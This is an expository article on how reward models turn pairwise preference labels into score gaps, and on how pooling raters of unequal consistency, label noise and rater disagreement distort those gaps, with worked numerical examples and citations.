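# How mixing raters and datasets of unequal consistency distorts reward-model gaps

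## How a reward model turns choices into score gaps

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single score. Developers train it on judgments of which of two responses is better, then use it to approximate those judgments automatically. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

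A reward model's scores have no natural unit. Training determines only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. This difference is the reward gap, which many papers call the margin. A gap can be large because one response is much better, or because the people who compared the two chose very consistently. Developers who pool labels from sources of unequal consistency can easily mistake consistent choices for a large difference in quality.

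### From a choice to a score

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a record of which response somebody chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the participant preferred that answer. Accuracy probably decided the choice, though the added caution may have helped. The entry doesn't show how strongly the participant preferred the second answer.

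A practical reason to collect choices instead of grades is that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). In many datasets, the rater is an AI judge, a language model that picks the better response.

The usual route from choices to scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, r, which turns the rule into

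P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The result is the win probability, the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. (A trap for anyone reading further: *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, calls this logarithm the item's utility. Below, utility means something else.)

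Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the win probability. Zhao proves that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt.

To build such a model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small linear head, which maps the model's internal summary of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in the case of LLaMA 7B) to one score. They then minimize, over all entries in the dataset, the loss

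−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss for an entry is 0.13 when the chosen response already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training makes large adjustments to the scores in the second case.

Where does the pushing stop? Suppose a share p of the labels on some pair favor response a, and write d for the gap r(a) − r(b). The average loss on the pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The slope reaches zero where σ(d) = p, that is, where

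d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the choice rate. If 88% of labels favor a, the gap is about 2, regardless of why the raters chose as they did.

Real datasets rarely provide a choice rate for a single pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each response typically enters only one comparison. N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula have far more comparisons per item; one had collected over 1.7 million among 130 models. A reward model can work with fewer because it scores text from learned features, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar pairs. The p in the formula is effectively an average over pairs that the network represents alike,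 regardless of who labeled them. Considered alone, a pair with one label has p = 1 and a best-fitting gap of infinity. Shared features and short training keep the gap finite (Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice).

### Utility, noise and the consistency parameter

Bradley and Terry's formula describes choices without explaining why a rater would ever choose the worse response. The standard explanation comes from the economics and psychology of choice, where it goes by the name of random utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets it out for RLHF. A rater holds some underlying utility u for each response. At the moment of choosing, a random amount adds to each utility, and the rater picks whichever sum is larger. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, convenient because the difference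 between two independent draws from it follows the logistic curve σ), then

P(a beats b) = σ(λ(u(a) − u(b))).

Here λ, the consistency parameter, is one divided by the scale of the noise. When λ is high, choices reliably follow the utility difference, and when it is near zero, they are close to coin flips. Papers also call λ rationality, or use its inverse, called temperature. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each crowd worker a multiplier of this kind between −1 and 1. A worker at 0 is a spammer who labels at random, and a worker at −1 systematically favors the worse item.

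Training fits r(a) − r(b) to the choices, which depend on λ(u(a) − u(b)). So the reward gap estimates λ times the utility difference rather than the utility difference itself.

| Utility difference | λ | Win probability | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 |

The first two rows have the same utility difference, but their gaps differ by a factor of four. The last row's utility difference is four times the first row's, but its raters are noisier, so no number of choices on that pair would distinguish the two rows.

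Most papers set λ to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which the noise has unit scale, and Sun and colleagues note that the constant can be absorbed into the utilities. This is harmless when a single λ applies to all the data, since it only changes the unit of measurement. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) likewise points out that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. It fixes the unit by requiring the weights to sum to one.

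No choice of unit helps if the multiplier λ varies within the data, but the reward can still be estimated if that variation has some structure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, uses a model from choice econometrics in which λ represents the rater's rationality or expertise and is a function with a fixed number of unknown parameters, estimated jointly with the reward. Without any such restriction, the choices show which response in each pair has the higher utility but not by how much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if every pair may have its own multiplier, then any set of utilities that puts each compared pair in the order most choices favored can reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly. For example, an 88% win rate fits a utility difference of 1 with a multiplier of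 2 just as well as a difference of 0.1 with a multiplier of 20.

### Inconsistency and disagreement

The noise described so far comes from within a single rater, but it can also come from differences between raters. Sun and colleagues derive the same Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each rater has a fixed personal bias toward or against each response, and that the randomness comes entirely from which rater the developer draws. They add that randomness in how raters choose leads to the same formula. A low λ may therefore reflect careless raters or careful raters who want different things.

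Inconsistency means one rater answers the same comparison differently on different occasions, while disagreement means different raters answer it differently.

Measurements of inconsistency are scarce because developers seldom ask the same person twice. In a small study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat a total of 75 comparisons of personalized replies after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. If every pair were equally close and nobody switched to a tie, that would correspond to raters who favor one side 80% of the time, or a reward gap of about 1.4. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". Random utility predicts a difference in that direction, but with 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, the difference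 could easily be due to chance.

Ratings of single responses can swing further. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Their objection to the random-utility reading deserves a hearing. They accept that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But a person with no view at all, or one who is reacting to wording or presentation order, also produces variable answers, and a noise term lumps all of these together. Nor is the variation always symmetric. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. A multiplier can shrink a preference toward indifference, but it cannot express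 a lean like that one. (Whether pairwise choices show the same lean is an open question, since these were ratings.)

Disagreement is easier to observe, and it is common. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026) calculated in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons, counting cases where only one of them called a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes most disagreements to raters' individual leanings on matters such as length or how to read a vague request, rather than to error.

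Suppose 88% of the labels on a pair of responses favor response a. This could happen because every rater picks a with probability 88% each time, or because 88% of raters always pick a and the other 12% always pick b. In both cases, two labels from different people conflict 21% of the time, and a reward model learns a gap of 2. Only asking the same person again can distinguish the two cases, because the answer changes 21% of the time in the first case and never changes in the second.

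*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a theorem for separating lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. It codes the two choices as +1 and −1 and averages each rater's answers over many hypothetical repeats. The rate at which different raters conflict, minus the rate at which one rater conflicts with themselves, equals half the variance of those averages across raters. Repeated answers from the same raters therefore show how much of the conflict is lasting. With only single anonymous answers, however many a developer collects, no statistical test can guarantee an error rate below one half in telling a divided population from a noisy one whose labels look the same. The labels can also look the same for a third population, people who would call the comparison a tie but guess when the form doesn't allow one. Only an option to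 abstain reveals this group. In simulations on purely synthetic data, a rule with 512 anonymous labels per comparison stayed near chance at distinguishing noise, lasting division and hidden ties.

The theorem assumes that, given a rater's leanings, the second answer is independent of the first. Raters may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The 68% agreement on repeats and 50% conflict between experts reported above come from different prompts and people, so subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless.

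### Hard labels, soft labels and what datasets keep

When several raters judge the same pair, a developer must choose between training on a hard label and a soft label. A hard label names one winner, often by majority vote, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes it as the more common approach. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each response. If three out of four raters prefer response a, the hard label is "a", and the loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the score gap grows. The soft label is 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1.

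Soft labels record how raters split, but not how strongly each one preferred a response or how consistently they would choose it. In converting MultiPref, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts "clearly better" and "slightly better" as one vote each and splits a tie into two half votes. Four raters who all find one response slightly better therefore produce the same label as four who find it clearly better. Because each rater answered only once, a soft label of 0.75 may reflect four wavering raters or one firm dissenter among the four.

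Many datasets do not allow soft labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent annotators for every response and found that many open datasets do not meet this requirement, some of them because their annotators, though diverse, each rated a different set of responses. Jha could not use PRISM to compare groups of raters because it assigns one participant to each conversation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an exception, with three to five independent annotations per sample from a workforce of over 6,400 people. However, it dropped the samples on which even the three closest annotations were far apart, so the most contested prompts are missing. In Jha's experience, few datasets keep each annotator's label, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more widely used of these lack the repeated items needed to measure inconsistency.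 A typical developer therefore has one label per pair, often with no record of who gave it.

A developer can use a trained reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many responses to a prompt, to choose top-scoring samples for fine-tuning a language model, or to drop low-scoring examples from a dataset. In RLHF, the language model learns to increase the score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Picking the best response to a single prompt requires only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order would work, as Sun and colleagues argue. RLHF and score cutoffs also depend on the size of the gaps, which in turn depends on the λ of whoever supplied the labels.

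## What pooling does to the gaps, worked through

On a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the choice rate. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove when this rule still holds across many pairs that share one set of scores. They split the Bradley–Terry loss into a constant and a mismatch term, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed win rate and the model's win probability, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some assignment of scores matches every observed win rate, training with unlimited data finds it. Otherwise, training gives a compromise that fits the common pairs best.

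Suppose for now that labels are unlimited and that the model can give each response any score.

### Consistency that differs by prompt

Raters judge answers to a factual question with λ = 2 and poems with λ = 0.4. One factual answer beats another by 1 unit of utility, and one poem beats another by 3. Raters then pick the better answer σ(2) = 88% of the time and the better poem σ(1.2) = 77% of the time, so the reward model learns gaps of 2 and 1.2. In general,

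r(x, a) − r(x, b) = λ(x) · (u(x, a) − u(x, b)),

where x is the prompt. The factual question gets the larger gap although its utility difference is a third of the other.

Within each prompt, λ(x) scales all the gaps by the same factor, so the responses keep their order and a gap twice as large as another remains twice as large.

The number of votes behind each label can have much the same effect as λ. If a developer asks three raters and records the majority, a win rate of 57.4% becomes 61.1%, and one of 95.3% becomes 99.3%. The gaps grow from 0.3 to 0.45 and from 3 to 5.0. Two datasets from the same raters can therefore produce gaps on different scales because one developer collected more votes per label.

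### Two pools that label the same pair

Suppose two rater pools, one with λ = 3 and one with λ = 0.3, supply equal numbers of labels on a pair whose utility difference is 1. The first pool picks the better response 95.3% of the time and the second 57.4%. The pooled win rate is 76.4%, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 1.17. A single pool with the average λ of 1.65 would give a gap of 1.65 and a win rate of 83.9%.

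The shortfall comes from the shape of σ, which flattens as it approaches 1. Moving from a gap of 1.65 up to 3 adds only 11 percentage points to the win rate, while moving from 1.65 down to 0.3 removes 26. The noisy pool pulls the average down further than the consistent pool can push it up. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for raters whose utilities differ, and it applies equally well to raters whose λ differs:

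pooled win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V.

Here m is the mean of the raters' individual gaps, V is their variance, and σ″, the curvature of σ, is negative whenever m is positive. With m = 1.65 and V = 1.82, the formula gives 75.5%, close to the exact 76.3%.

The loss gets worse as the utility difference grows:

| Utility difference | Gap at the average λ | Pooled gap | Pooled gap ÷ utility difference |
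|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 3.72 | 0.37 |

The mixed pool's multiplier depends on how close the pair is, so no single λ describes the mixture. For close pairs, the pool behaves like a single rater with the average λ. For lopsided pairs, the consistent raters almost all agree, so nearly all the dissent comes from the noisy pool, and the multiplier falls toward that pool's 0.3.

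Pooling also breaks the additivity that scores require. Take three responses with utilities 2, 1 and 0. The mixed pool's win rates imply a gap of 1.17 between neighbors and 1.53 between the best and the worst, but two gaps of 1.17 add up to 2.34. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters is not itself a Bradley–Terry rater. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put neighbors 0.94 apart and the best and worst 1.87 apart. If they compare only neighbors, the model fits its data perfectly but predicts that the best response beats the worst 91% of the time, when the true rate is 82%.

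### Labels flipped at random

Raters can also be careless in a different way, by reversing a fixed share ε of their labels, however obvious the comparison. A true win rate p then becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Even when p is 1, this is only 1 − ε, so no gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε).

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | Learned gap, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 |
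| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Flipping labels multiplies very small gaps by about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 or 0.5 here. It shrinks large gaps far more. With a quarter of the labels flipped, gaps of 3 and 5 become almost equal.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the use of a fixed error probability in reward learning to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats it and the λ model as two accounts of a rater who does not try hard. In the fixed-error model, the rater attends to a fraction of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest, so a rater who attends to 80% of them flips 10% of the labels. In the λ model, the rater has a low λ.

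The two accounts differ most on easy pairs. If the utility difference is 10, a rater with λ = 0.3 still gets the comparison right 95% of the time, but the coin-tosser is never right more than 90% of the time. Easy pairs also help catch careless raters. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theory that test questions mixed in with the real ones should have nearly certain answers.

### Two camps, each certain

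In the last case, every rater is consistent, with 60% always choosing response a and 40% always choosing b. The gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. It would be the same if the majority barely preferred a and the minority found it appalling, as long as each rater still made the same choice every time.

If the camps are not quite certain, with individual gaps of g and −g, the pooled win rate is 0.6σ(g) + 0.4σ(−g). Flipping 40% of the majority's labels gives the same formula, so the data can't distinguish a 40% minority with opposite preferences from a 40% error rate. If the minority is real, a developer who corrects for the supposed errors would restore the majority's preference and delete the minority's.

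Some raters may also have had no preference and guessed. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many guessers a given win rate allows if each guess is a fair coin toss. At a 60% win rate, anywhere from none to 80% of the raters could have guessed. If 80% guessed, the other 20% all prefer a, and half of the guessers chose a.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated the camps with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites and equally common. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferences. The model's output probabilities then imply a reward gap. A single model trained on all three personalities' choices had average gaps of 0.03 and 0.02 in favor of what the two opposed personalities chose. Models trained separately on each of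 those two had average gaps of 0.98 and 1.23.

### When the order of responses survives

A developer who only wants the best response to each prompt can accept shrunken gaps if the order is right. Pooling preserves the order of every compared pair if the same mix of raters judges every pair on the prompt and all of those raters order the responses the same way. Each rater then picks the better response more than half the time, so the mix does too. The better response also beats any third response more often than the worse one does.

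The fitted scores also keep the right order if the developer draws both responses in each comparison from the same distribution. Shirali and colleagues show that the scores then rank responses by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count, and the better response has the higher average.

If the pairs are chosen less evenly, the reward model can rank responses in the wrong order even when the raters agree on the right one. Suppose an equal mix of raters with λ = 3 and λ = 0.3 judges responses a, b, m and c, whose utilities are 2.5, 2, 1 and 0. The developer compares b with m, m with c, and a with c. The first two pairs each differ in utility by 1 and produce a reward gap of 1.17, so the model places b 2.34 above c. The third pair differs by 2.5 but produces a gap of only 1.65, because the mixture compresses large differences. The model therefore ranks b above a, even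 though its predictions match every comparison in its training data.

Pooling can more easily produce the wrong order when different pools judge different pairs on the same prompt. Suppose a, b and c have utilities 2, 1 and 0. A pool with λ = 3 compares b with c and produces a gap of 3, while a pool with λ = 0.3 compares a with c and produces a gap of 0.6. The model then scores b 2.4 points above a, although everyone considers a better. Enough direct comparisons of a and b would expose the conflict, but datasets with one or two comparisons per prompt rarely contain them.

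When users rank responses in opposite orders, consistency alone can decide which response wins. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. The first assigns three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. With λ = 1 and all pairs compared equally often, the first response leads the second by about 0.07. Lowering λ to 0.5 for everyone puts the second ahead by about 0.04, even though no one's utilities have changed. The second response has the higher average utility, 5 against 4.5. Both gaps are tiny, given that each user's own utilities for these two responses differ by 5 or 6 points.

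Opposed camps can even produce circular win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* works through an example in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two times in three. Three equal camps with the firm rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b would produce these win rates. Matching each pair's win rate would take a gap of log 2, about 0.69, but the three gaps around the circle must sum to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

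Even where the order of the responses is preserved, learning it takes more labels when consistency is low. At λ = 3 and a utility difference of 1, a single label is correct 95% of the time. At λ = 0.3 and the same utility difference, reaching that reliability takes a majority vote over about 120 labels.

### Why more data cannot recover the scale

The first case, in which λ varies by prompt, looks as if enough data might fix it. It can't, and the proof takes one line. Choose any positive number c(x) for each prompt, multiply all the utilities on that prompt by it, and divide λ(x) by it:

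(λ(x) / c(x)) · (c(x)u(x, a) − c(x)u(x, b)) = λ(x) · (u(x, a) − u(x, b)).

Every choice probability on every prompt stays the same, so the two sets of utilities give the same probability to any dataset of within-prompt comparisons. No statistical method can favor one of them. More labels make the estimate of the product more precise but don't reduce the uncertainty about how it splits into its two factors.

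The data on the factual question and the poems fit two sets of values equally well. If λ is 2 for the factual question and 0.4 for the poems, the utility differences are 1 and 3, and raters care more about the poems. If λ is 1 for both, the utility differences are 2 and 1.2, and raters care more about the factual answer.

Asking the same raters the same questions again does not settle this. Saravanan and colleagues showed that repeats can separate inconsistency from disagreement, but repeats only measure each rater's choice probability more accurately, and that probability depends on the product. Having several known raters on each prompt does not help either. We can tell from their choices that one is, say, twice as consistent as another, but dividing everyone's λ by the same c(x) preserves that ratio. Gaussian reward models, which give each response a spread as well as a mean, are ambiguous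 in a similar way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying their means and spreads by one constant leaves all choices unchanged.

Raters' choices alone can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling λ and halving the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating a rater's λ requires a calibration reward, meaning a set of items whose reward the developer already knows. Another option is to assume a form for λ, but part of it must still be known in advance. The function for λ in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* includes a known term that is nonzero for at least some raters, which rules out such rescaling.

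Assumptions about the reward can also help identify λ(x). If accuracy adds the same utility on every prompt, then a smaller effect of accuracy on choices must reflect a lower λ, and c(x) is no longer free. But the effect may also be smaller because raters care less about accuracy on some prompts, such as requests for a poem. Within-prompt choices cannot distinguish between these explanations, so any estimate of λ(x) is only as reliable as the argument for the assumption.

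### Hidden types of rater

Binary choices hide both who the raters are and how much they care. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a short example. Half the population has tastes β, a weight for each feature of a response, and the other half has exactly opposite tastes, −β. On any pair, the two halves choose a with probabilities σ(z) and σ(−z), which average to 50% whatever the size of β. In a larger population, replacing any two raters of opposite tastes with two others who are also opposites leaves every pooled win rate unchanged.

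Besides hiding the raters' types, pooling can hide which response has the higher average utility. Suppose λ = 1 for everyone and 60% of labels favor a. This could happen if every rater prefers a by 0.41, or if 82% prefer a by 1 and 18% prefer b by 5.8. Average utility favors a in the first population and b in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices are not enough, in general, to determine which response has the higher average utility, and that standard estimators cannot recover how much raters' utilities vary. Two labels from the same person are enough to estimate that variation approximately. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the average can be recovered by also using the time raters take to choose, under a model in which all raters weigh evidence up to the same threshold before they answer.

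Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal the types. For example, half of a population might give a very formal reply, a neutral one and a very casual one utilities of 3, 0 and −3, while the other half gives them −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise win rate is then 50%, the same as in a population that is indifferent among the replies. But when offered all three at once, only 5% of this population picks the neutral reply, compared with 33% of the indifferent population. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that tastes are unrelated to which responses people see. Many binary choices per rater would also work, but the number required grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

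*MoPLEx* (2026) gives a stricter rule, that rankings of m responses cannot identify k types if m is at most 2k − 1. Two types would need rankings of at least four responses, and three types at least six. The two results are compatible because *MoPLEx* lets each type score a fixed set of responses in any way, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues tie the scores to shared features. In the *MoPLEx* synthetic test, pairwise comparisons recovered three or four types no better than random guessing.

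The practical benefit of three-way choices is less clear. In the simulation with opposed personalities, they raised accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, but lowered it slightly for the third personality. When the true types were known during training, accuracy was 76% and 77%.

### What shared features change

A real reward model cannot score each response independently, because it fits an average win rate over the pairs that its features fail to separate. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* proves that, when the merged responses belong to the same prompt, the excess loss splits exactly into two parts. One part comes from the distinctions that the features drop, and the other from win rates that no set of scores could match. Excess loss here means the loss beyond that of a model that predicts every win rate correctly.

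Similar averaging can happen across prompts. Suppose the pools with λ = 3 and λ = 0.3 each label their own prompts, always with a utility difference of 1. If the network can distinguish the two pools' prompts, perhaps because one pool handled code and the other handled small talk, it learns gaps of 3 and 0.3. If it can't, it learns a gap of 1.17 on both. Better features therefore make the win probabilities more accurate but the gaps less comparable across prompts, because each gap more closely reflects its own pool's λ.

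Another drawback of richer features is that they expose more circular preferences, because they separate responses that a cruder model would have merged. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* found that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

The length of training distorts the gaps further. When a gap is near its best-fitting value, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. This factor is 0.24 at a win rate of 57.4% but only 0.045 at 95.3%, so stopping early tends to leave the largest gaps furthest below their targets. If training runs so long that the network begins to memorize single labels, every gap widens, including gaps on pairs where the raters chose almost at random.

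## Deciding what a reward gap should stand for

A developer who knows that reward gaps mix how strongly raters prefer a response with how consistently they prefer it still has to choose which of the two a gap should measure. For example, suppose two answers to a request for a packing list differ only in layout, and 95% of raters prefer the one with bullet points. On a question about painkillers, one answer recommends a dangerous dose and the other warns against it. 60% of raters prefer the warning, and the other 40% prefer the dangerous answer because it is direct. In this example, raters always pick the response they prefer, and everyone cares about layout by 0.1 units of utility. Those who prefer the warning care by 5 units, and those who prefer the direct answer care by 1.

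| | Bullet points | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters in favor | 95% | 60% |
| Reward gap (log-odds) | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Average utility difference | 0.09 | 2.6 |

Training on choices gives the bullet points a reward gap seven times as large as the warning's, but averaging the raters' utilities makes the warning 29 times as important as the bullet points. The results differ because the gap here measures how much raters agree, while the average measures how strong their preferences are.

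### The case for agreement

Raters' choices measure agreement. To interpret a reward gap as strength of preference, we have to make an assumption about λ that we can't test with any number of choices, as the examples of the factual question and the poems showed.

A developer can also test a gap that stands for agreement. A gap of 2.94 would mean that a new rater from the same pool will prefer the bullet points 95% of the time, which the developer can check by collecting new labels. Raters' choices can't be used in this way to test whether a gap reflects how strongly they prefer a response.

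Letting the gap stand for agreement also restrains a system on questions that divide people. A gap of 0.41 gives training little reason to favor either painkiller answer strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled training as favoring responses that most people find tolerable over those with devoted supporters and firm opponents. It also reports the standard complaint that bland responses therefore beat distinctive ones.

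A small gap limits how hard training pushes but doesn't change the direction of the push. If 60% of raters had preferred the dangerous dose by 1 unit of utility and 40% had preferred the warning by 5, the gap would favor the dangerous dose by 0.41, even though average utility would favor the warning by 1.4.

### The case for strength

RLHF trains a language model to raise its average score over all prompts, but a training run can rarely improve every answer. The gap on one prompt therefore determines how much loss on another is worth accepting. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choices between responses cannot show how much one improvement is worth relative to another. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so both corrections get the same gap. In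 their illustration, one model fixes a medical error worth 100 units, and another makes improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

Training does make such trade-offs. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked on 100 validation examples, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. (Mislabeled pairs would account for some of that.)

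Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion about tasks such as trip planning, where an answer can succeed to different degrees. Even with unlimited, error-free rankings, training may fail to get close to the best outcome, so hiring more careful raters would not be enough. They call for human scores grounded in the outcome.

Sloppy labels are another reason to want the gap to stand for strength of preference. In the extreme case that Saravanan and colleagues calculated, 80% of the raters behind a 60% win rate had guessed, and nobody who read the painkiller answers would have wanted the dangerous dose. A developer who read the resulting gap of 0.41 as a division of opinion would hold back from strongly favoring the safe answer only because tired raters had guessed.

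Someone who thinks the gap should stand for rater agreement can reply that the developer should first remove the random error and let the gap reflect the remaining disagreement. That works for the tired raters if the developer can tell error from disagreement, but it doesn't help with the spelling error.

### Pooled training follows the Borda count

When a prompt has three or more responses, ordinary training ranks them by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. Its rewards therefore don't quite reflect agreement either, if agreement means siding with the majority.

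Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. They prove that if a developer pools labels across hidden contexts and every pair of responses is equally common, the learned scores rank the responses by their Borda counts.

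The proof starts at the best fit, where changing any one response's score cannot lower the loss. This holds only when the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed average. A higher score means a higher predicted average against the same opponents, so the scores and the observed averages have the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank tournament players.

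Siththaranjan and colleagues motivate their paper with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, but the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

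With only two responses, the Borda count just follows the majority. A third response can pull it away from the majority and from average utility at the same time. Suppose c is a copy of b with a clumsy sentence added, and students fall into two groups with these utilities:

| Response | 60% of students | 40% of students | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% |
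| b | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 70% |
| c | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 20% |

Response a has the highest average utility, and 60% of students prefer it to each of the others. But b wins every comparison with c, which lifts b's average win rate above a's. As a result, the best-fitting score for b is about 0.3 higher than the score for a. Without c in the data, a would lead b by 0.41, so including c reverses the sign of the gap even though nobody ranks c first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and they propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

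Hard labels would make response a the winner again. Training on majority labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule, and response a wins both of its contests.

The Borda count and average utility give the same order when hidden context acts as plain noise, meaning that every response's deviations from its average utility are independent draws from one distribution. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the large deviations all fall on one answer. In such cases, the Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than an average would. This disadvantages the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

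### How far training can fall short of average utility

A developer may want reward gaps to represent strength of preference, and aim for the highest average utility, but have only raters' choices as data. Anonymous choices do not in general determine average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large, even with two raters, two responses and unlimited labels.

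A developer may not need exact utilities to find a good response, though. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the trained model's average utility. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations of users. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users share one λ (β in their notation).

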